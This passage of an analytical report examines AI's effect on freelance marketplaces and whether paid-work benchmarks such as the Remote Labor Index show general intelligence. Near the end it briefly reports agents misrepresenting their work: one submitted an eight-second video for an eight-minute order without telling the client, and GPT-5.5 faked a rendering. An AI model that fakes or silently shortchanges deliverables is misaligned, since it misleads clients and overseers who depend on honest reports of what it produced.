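They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each prediction among the blocks. Suppose there are only two blocks, and the model predicts 1.0 contracts for an average worker. For one worker, it predicts 1.4 from her experience alone, 1.1 from her price alone, and 1.6 from both. Adding her experience raises the prediction by 0.4 when her price is left out and by 0.5 when it is included, so the Shapley value of her experience is the average, 0.45. The value of her price is the average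 of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15. The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between her prediction and the average worker's. With four blocks, the researchers needed 16 versions of the model, one for each combination.

The table shows how the blocks' contributions changed in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work.

| | All quarters after ChatGPT's release | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
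| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human capital | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as a sign that AI is turning freelance labour into a commodity, with clients seeing workers as more interchangeable and caring more about price. The contributions of the blocks must add up to the predicted demand, so when demand falls, some of them must fall too. The researchers acknowledge this and put more weight on the rise in the contribution of price.

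Another weakness of the measure is that a profile also reveals the worker's trade. The researchers' own check shows that workers with similar descriptions often do the same type of work. If clients need fewer translators, the model can estimate a smaller contribution from translators' profiles, even if clients who do hire a translator care as much about qualifications as before. The fall in the contribution of human capital is therefore weak evidence that clients value experience less.

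Siddiq and Zhang ran a more direct test by comparing workers within the same market. They split workers into halves by the strength of their profiles, and separately by hourly rate. In the last four quarters, the advantage of a strong profile had shrunk by 10.3% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. Demand had also shifted by 7.9% away from higher-priced workers.

The researchers shuffled the AI-exposure scores among Upwork's types of work 2,000 times to see how easily chance could produce such results. The effect was at least as large as the real one in 16.7% of shuffles for strong profiles and 12.4% for price, so neither result is convincing alone. Both effects were that large in only 0.5% of shuffles. This supports the idea that clients have become more sensitive to price, but doesn't firmly establish it.

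The sample also affects the result because it includes only people who had a contract in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. This leaves out newcomers and workers who closed their accounts. If a client gives a job to a newcomer instead of an established translator, the study records a lost contract even though the client still hired a person. The percentages are also approximate because workers had no contracts in more than half of the quarters, and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

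Deciding which work is exposed to AI is also difficult. The exposure scores come from earlier estimates of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. Translators score 0.80, writers 0.615, web developers 0.308 and data scientists 0.25, but software developers score only 0.053 and graphic designers zero. Today's agents do well at programming, and Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that image generators had reduced designers' work. AI has therefore affected some of the workers counted as unexposed, so the estimated fall in demand is probably too small.

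### Larger budgets and fewer small jobs

OpenAI and Upwork published the most recent large study of this market on 10 November 2026. According to OpenAI's summary, demand is shifting between freelance services and clients want new combinations of skills. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures for prices and hours, with data up to April 2026. Compared with other jobs in the same field and month, AI-related postings had about 52% higher fixed-price budgets, but the midpoint of the hourly rates that clients offered was only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

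The most likely explanation is that AI-related projects are larger, so clients mostly pay for more hours rather than higher hourly rates. But the budgets and hours come from different contracts, and the study doesn't show that adding AI to a project makes it larger. A client who wants AI built into a company's systems may have planned a large project from the start.

This study may also help explain an earlier figure from Upwork, which said in July 2026 that freelancers doing AI work earned 34% more an hour than those who didn't use AI. Earnings differ from advertised rates, but much of the 34% may come from the kind of work these freelancers do. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings from this work rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65).

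Small jobs have become less common. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced clients' activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to IT Business Net. The total value of transactions on Upwork fell by about 4% to $966 million in the second quarter of 2026, although spending per active client reached a record. On Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, the number of annual buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million, while spending per buyer rose by 12.9% to $373. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 18% in total spending.

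Higher average spending per client can be a sign of a shrinking market. If one client spends $100 and another spends $900, the average is $500. If the small client leaves, the average rises to $900, but freelancers have lost $100 of work.

Records from Useme, a Polish platform that handles freelancers' contracts and payments, show how much trends differ by type of work. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports the changes over the year to September 2026, based on nearly 125,000 contracts.

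| Type of work | Number of contracts | Median contract value |
|---|---|---|
| Video production | Up by more than two-thirds | – |
| Graphic design | +4% | +18% |
| Copywriting | −12% | Up by more than 22% |
| Translation | −14% | – |

Useme's president says clients now give simple writing and translation jobs to AI. The median for copywriting could be higher because projects got larger, or just because the cheapest ones disappeared. These are year-on-year changes on one platform with no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change AI caused.

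### Why demand and capability can move in opposite directions

Demand for freelance writing fell in 2023, when ChatGPT was a chatbot that returned text. More than two years later, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients evidently bought less freelance work without needing an agent that could match a professional on a whole project.

A small-business owner who used to pay $50 for a blog post can write one with a chatbot in half an hour. If she values her time at $40 an hour, the post costs her $20. It may be worse than the freelancer's, and a benchmark judge might fail it, but she can accept that to save $30. The freelancer loses the job even though the chatbot couldn't have done it without the owner, who knows her customers, chooses the topic and corrects mistakes.

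PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,098 US consumers. Of those who had needed digital or creative work, 57.5% used AI to do it themselves and 19.1% paid or hired someone. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzes more than 800,000 messages from US users of ChatGPT. Of the messages about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5% concerned work from an occupation other than the user's. Neither source shows how many of these people would otherwise have hired a freelancer, and some would have done the work without AI or not at all.

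Demand can also rise for work that AI does well. If AI lets a freelancer make a video in less time, she can charge less, and clients who couldn't afford videos before may start to order them. Whether total spending rises depends on how strongly clients respond to the price. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand. In a simple model, the number of projects is

Q = Ap^(−ε),

where p is the price, A is the size of the market and ε is the elasticity. Total spending is pQ, so if the price halves, spending changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1). With an elasticity of 1.5, spending rises by about 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by about 29%. The same improvement in AI can therefore enlarge one freelance market and shrink another.

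The amount of human work depends on how long each job takes as well as its price. If AI cut the human time needed for a video by 60%, from ten hours to four, and clients went from ordering ten videos a month to ordering 30, freelancers' total work would rise from 100 hours to 120. If clients ordered only 20 videos, it would fall to 80 hours.

This may be happening with video production in Poland. Rzeczpospolita attributes part of the industry's growth to AI, which helps produce advertisements and speeds up editing. On Freelancehunt, a Ukrainian platform that also operates in Poland, postings there for videos made with AI rose by 137% in the year to October. But clients may also want more short videos for social media whether or not AI makes them cheaper.

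Contract records also don't show whether a person or an agent did the work. A freelancer can give a whole project to an agent, check the result and deliver it, and still appear in the records as an ordinary worker. If many freelancers did this, agents could do a large share of the work on a platform while the number of contracts and the prices stayed the same.

Laws and the wider economy also affect freelancers. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the number of self-employed people in the Netherlands fell by 62,000 in a year to 1.2 million, mainly because the authorities had become stricter about employers who disguise staff as freelancers. Among young people in creative and language occupations, the number fell from 13,000 to 11,000, a larger percentage fall than in the total. AI is a plausible cause in these occupations, but the Dutch statistics office doesn't say whether it contributed.

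Market records are better for showing how AI affects freelancers' work and income than for measuring what agents can do. A fall in demand for freelancers could mean that agents have learned to complete whole projects, that clients are accepting poorer work from chatbots, or that clients have overestimated AI and will soon return. Demand could also rise, either because AI is too weak to replace freelancers or because it is good enough to make their work much cheaper.

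The records also lag behind the technology. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, and the OpenAI and Upwork data on prices and hours end in April, months before Claude Fable 5.2 reached an automation rate of 41.3%. Newer records would still need to show who or what did the work, how much a person had to correct, and whether the client accepted it. Upwork could collect some of this by asking clients and freelancers when a contract closes, but freelancers who had passed off an agent's work as their own would have a reason to lie.

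## Whether success at paid work is evidence of general intelligence

Some researchers and executives take success at paid work as a sign that AI is approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several competing definitions. Some definitions describe the work a system can do, so success at work is almost automatically evidence of AGI. Others describe mental abilities, so treating success at work as evidence requires an argument that it reflects those abilities.

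### Definitions based on work

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test". A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers can track progress by the share of those jobs that machines do acceptably. The automation rate in the Remote Labor Index is similar, but it counts projects instead of jobs. Nilsson argued that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid work. But automating that work wouldn't show that AI had reached human level, because engineers could in principle do it with thousands of special-purpose machines. Nilsson preferred a single system that people could teach to do any job.

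OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours they take or the wages they earn, and the definition doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the test. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. If GDPval's tasks represented all valuable work, the model would already have outperformed people at most of it. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the best agent at the time completed about 4% of projects.

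Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test of business skill in 2023. An AI would get $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million by selling products online. He meant this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI. Profit is a clear measure, but it depends partly on luck. If 20 agents each have a 5% chance of multiplying their money tenfold with a reckless bet on one product, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

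Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted a similar test in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang replied that "we've achieved AGI" and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value. Few AI researchers accept this definition, according to Fortune, because most definitions of AGI involve matching a wide range of human mental skills, and building a successful company may not require all of them.

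For several years, a large contract between Microsoft and OpenAI also depended on the meaning of AGI, because Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved it. The companies therefore needed a more concrete definition than the charter's. According to press reports that Willison cites, they agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel verified AGI.

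The companies replaced these terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft says that OpenAI's payments will now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. A declaration of AGI would therefore no longer change what OpenAI owes Microsoft. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

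### Definitions based on mental abilities

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Suppose two agents start with the same knowledge and learn to turn a scanned floor plan into an equally clean CAD file, but one needs 20 examples and the other needs 20,000. Chollet would call the first agent more intelligent. The Remote Labor Index can't distinguish between them because judges see only the finished work.

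*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides this into ten abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from more than a century of ability tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to an AI system's score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

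| Ability | Example of what it involves | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a text and writing clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
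| Working memory | Keeping a short list in mind while changing it | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Remembering a client's preferences from last week | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Imagining how a flat shape folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
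| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition of AGI, pointing out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

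In October 2025, GPT-5 had an AGI score of 57% and completed 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Several researchers, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, worked on both measures. The results are compatible because the AGI score adds up scores for separate abilities, while a project can fail because the agent lacks just one. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of managing each of five skills, it would complete about 3% of projects that needed all five.

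### The argument from varied work

The argument that connects the two kinds of definition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Paid work is varied, and new kinds of work keep appearing.
2. A narrow system could do all of today's paid work only if its developers had tuned it to each kind.
3. An AI system does all of this work without such tuning.
4. Therefore, the system probably has general abilities, which it could also use for new kinds of work.

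Mazeika and colleagues make a version of this argument in their discussion of the Remote Labor Index, contrasting AI with the electronic calculator. Calculators took over the work of people who did arithmetic for a living. Those people could retrain for other jobs, but calculators couldn't do those jobs because they lacked people's general mental skills. The researchers argue that an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting", that is, by learning things that also work on new cases instead of the details of its training examples, would probably have many of those skills and could automate new jobs as they arose.

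Their claim is about a future system that can do all remote work. When they made it, the best agent completed 2.5% of their test projects. Treating a partial score as a sign of AGI requires the stronger claim that each increase in the score reflects an increase in general ability.

A single model that can write code, draft a report and make sound effects is more general than a calculator, but it may be much less general than a person. It could have learned a large collection of separate skills, one for each kind of work that its developers expected. A client would notice this only when a job didn't fit any of those skills.

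Bayes' rule shows how much the second premise matters:

new odds = old odds × P(success | general) / P(success | collection of skills).

Here, the odds are those of a system having general ability rather than a collection of skills, and each P is the probability of a high score under one of those two descriptions. Suppose an observer starts with even odds and thinks a general system would have an 80% chance of a high score, compared with 40% for a system with a collection of skills. A high score then raises the odds to two to one, or a probability of 67%. If the test contained only kinds of work that the developers couldn't have prepared for, the 40% chance might fall to 4%. The same high score would then raise the odds to 20 to one, or a probability of about 95%.

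### Training for known kinds of work

The categories in the Remote Labor Index and the occupations in GDPval are public, so developers know what kinds of work to prepare for. They can train a model on similar projects even if the test stays private.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing test questions or using similar but distinct ones. For the apartment redesign, testers could change the floor plan and furniture, which would expose an agent that had memorised the original apartment but not one that had practised on many others.

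Defenders of the argument can reply that people train for work too. An architect has spent years drawing floor plans, but that doesn't suggest she lacks general intelligence. Training on many kinds of work might also give a model skills that carry over to other kinds, such as noticing what a brief leaves out or checking a finished file against the brief. Targeted training therefore doesn't show that a system is narrow, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the system is general, because a narrow system could have earned the same score.

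Testers could settle whether agents succeed through general ability or practice by including work that neither agents nor people have practised. For example, they might commission projects in a newly written design program and give agents and professionals the same manual and number of hours. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of familiar projects, but one completes 55% of the unfamiliar ones and the other 5%. Only the first agent's results would be evidence of general ability. Without such a comparison, Claude Fable 5.2's jump to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index could reflect better general skills, more practice on similar projects, or both.

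### Clients, colleagues and learning on the job

The projects in the Remote Labor Index require no contact with clients or colleagues, and GDPval's tasks are similarly self-contained. Each brief contains all the instructions, so an agent doesn't need to remember what a client wanted last month. Hendrycks and colleagues do test this kind of memory. In one example, the AI has to format a balance sheet to match a new standard that the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. This fault would matter in almost any office job, but a set of separate projects can't reveal it.

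Agents can partly make up for a lack of long-term memory by loading old messages and files into the model's working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is inefficient and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated information. They think such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", create a false impression of general ability. Web search, for example, can hide how unreliably a model recalls facts on its own.

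However, a client has little reason to care how an agent remembers if the work gets done. An accountant with a poor memory who keeps excellent notes can still do the accounts. An agent with good notes would likewise meet a work-based definition of general intelligence, though Hendrycks and colleagues would still count the missing memory against it. AI also does some of the excluded work well, such as content writing.

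This reply works only if the notes stay reliable over time, which a one-shot project can't show. Testers could have agents and freelancers each serve one client for six months, with instructions that change and occasionally contradict each other. The shop that Anthropic's agents ran for months is closer to such a test than a one-shot project is.

### Failures hidden in an average

An AI can also get a high overall score while failing completely at some kinds of work. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI with a 90% AGI score that can't store long-term memories. They compare intelligence to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

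The Remote Labor Index has 23 categories of work. If they were all the same size, Fable 5.2's 99 successes could all have come from ten of them, with every project in the other thirteen a failure. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the total doesn't rule it out.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores of n categories together and takes the nth root. An agent that scores 100% in nine categories and zero in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90% but a geometric mean of zero. The geometric mean would be too harsh for a benchmark with about ten projects per category. An agent that could do 20% of the work in one category would fail all ten projects about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and its whole score would then be zero. With 30 projects per category, the chance of failing them all would fall to about 0.1%.

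Few people can both arrange music and draw mechanical parts in CAD, so a rule against complete failure in any field would disqualify nearly every human. People who can't arrange music have usually never studied it, whereas being unable to store new memories would make any trade hard to learn. The ten abilities in the AGI score are ones that most educated adults have, so a zero in one of them is more serious than a zero in one category of freelance work.

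Project scores don't distinguish missing knowledge from weak mental abilities. An agent might fail a 3D animation project because it never learned the software or because it can't see that an object is the wrong shape. Practice with the software would help only with the first problem. Mazeika and colleagues link many of the 2025 failures to weak mental abilities. Their explanation is plausible, but they based it on judges' comments about finished files and did not test each agent's abilities separately.

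### What a price measures

The price of a job depends on how much thought it requires, but also on how many people can do it, who is legally allowed to do it and how urgently the client needs it. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average project in the Remote Labor Index, which paid about $600 for 29 hours of work. At $600 for two hours, the lawyer would earn about 14 times as much per hour as the freelancer, but that doesn't mean the legal work requires 14 times the intelligence.

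The argument from varied work does not depend on prices, though. Payment matters only as evidence that somebody wanted the result, which keeps artificial puzzles out of the test. The automation rate, for instance, does not take prices into account. Prices are a bigger problem for measures such as dollars earned, for the old $100 billion profit test and for the charter's phrase "economically valuable work".

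Falling prices can make an AI seem further from AGI. Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, each worth $50 million a year, and AI learns to do the first. It can now do half of all work by value. Competition then lowers the price of that work by 90%, so the same amount is worth $5 million. AI's share of the total value has fallen from 50% to about 9%, although its abilities haven't changed. Anyone who applies OpenAI's definition by value therefore has to choose between prices from before and after automation.

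### What perfect and low scores would show

An agent that completed all 240 projects would match or beat professional freelancers at animation, architecture, music, data analysis and many other kinds of work. Probably no human could do that alone. A perfect score would also be strong statistical evidence about similar projects, because an agent with a true success rate below 98.8% would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 240. A perfect score in a single category of ten projects would be much weaker evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of 74% would complete all ten about 5% of the time.

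These calculations apply only to projects like those in the test. Brand and Burnham think the benchmarks' names overstate their scope, because remote labour includes far more than the Remote Labor Index contains, and GDP includes far more than GDPval covers. A perfect score would meet part of a work-based definition of AGI. Whether it also showed general mental ability would depend on how much the developers had trained the agent for the kinds of work tested.

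A low score is even harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues use a whole market of specialists as their standard, while Hendrycks and colleagues use one well-educated adult. An architect who also edits video professionally might complete every project in two of the 23 categories. If the categories were equal in size, she would score about 9%, less than half the 20.8% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored in November 2026. This doesn't show that Astra is more intelligent, because the benchmark doesn't measure her ability to learn new skills, such as animation, over the next year. Both Nilsson and Chollet would regard that ability as more important than her current skills.

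The 2.5% score in 2025 didn't show that agents lacked general intelligence, just as a lawyer's failure to produce a 3D model wouldn't show that the lawyer lacked it. The ways agents failed are more informative. Someone with no training in animation can see that an eight-second video is shorter than the eight minutes a client ordered. A person who didn't know how to make the longer video would normally tell the client, but the agent submitted the short one.

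By the summer of 2026, some faults were closer to those of an inexperienced specialist, such as the crude prongs on Fable 5's engagement ring. Such faults would suggest progress in general skills if they were typical, but the Center for AI Safety described only three projects in detail. In one of them, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, which was not a problem of missing craft skills. Sorting failures into missing specialist knowledge, poor checking and false claims would give better evidence about general ability than the score alone.

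A human comparison group would help too. Testers could ask capable people without specialist training to attempt the same projects, with web access and the same time limit as the agents. An agent that completed 20% of the projects would be ahead of these generalists if they completed 5%, but behind them if they completed 50%.

### How people have read the results

Researchers mostly discussed the early scores in terms of what agents could do for clients. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that agents were far from able to handle the variety of remote work on their own, but they also wrote that current AI already had a substantial share of the generality of the human mind. They interpreted GDPval's higher scores as a sign that AI could help workers, not that it could complete whole projects. Upwork's chief technology officer was similarly cautious, as were Brand and Burnham.

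The Center for AI Safety's later prediction that AI might soon do all remote work was about automation. By the definition Hendrycks and colleagues use, it could come true before AI has every mental ability of an educated adult.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on it as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but let users decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

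Three days later, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. The Next Web (2026) notes that he left out Brockman's hedge and made the claim about a product his company hadn't built. But Nvidia did supply the chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang's post mentioned 100,000 of them, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

Much of the dispute concerned games rather than paid work. Brockman promoted Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The benchmark puts an agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. This is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a freelance project is, because it tests how efficiently an agent learns. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which removed its reasoning after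 every move, and 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep that reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, on average.

The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and lack the open-endedness of the real world. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. Tests of paid work also measure only part of general intelligence.

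In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and apparently a real advance, but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He thought it would do best where a computer can check the answer. He stressed that these views were tentative, and he had not had early access. GPT-6 Astra later scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, which fits his prediction because most of those projects have no single answer that a program could check. But an able human without specialist training might have scored lower on the same projects.

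He was harsher about Huang, who he said had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Marcus shared a ten-point definition of AGI and said Astra met only one or two of the points. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he acknowledged its progress in areas such as programming but saw no evidence of general ability. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also accuse people who announce AGI of confusing benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. This criticism applies less to tests of paid work than to exams or puzzles, but an agent that gets a complete brief and never hears from the client still needs much less flexibility than a worker.

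Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The research firm points out that he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then judged Astra by a different list, which includes abilities that look more like superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because most well-educated adults would also fail a test that required superhuman abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their framework so that anyone can grade a system by hand. If both sides used it to score Astra, they would at least be arguing about the same abilities.

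The paid-work results give only limited support to the claim that Astra meets the definition of general intelligence in OpenAI's own charter. According to Business Standard, Astra shows progress toward the autonomy that the charter requires. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. On the Remote Labor Index, it fell short of the freelancer on nearly four-fifths of the projects. Even Fable 5.2 equalled or outperformed the freelancer on only 41.3% of them, and the charter requires AI to outperform people, not just equal them.
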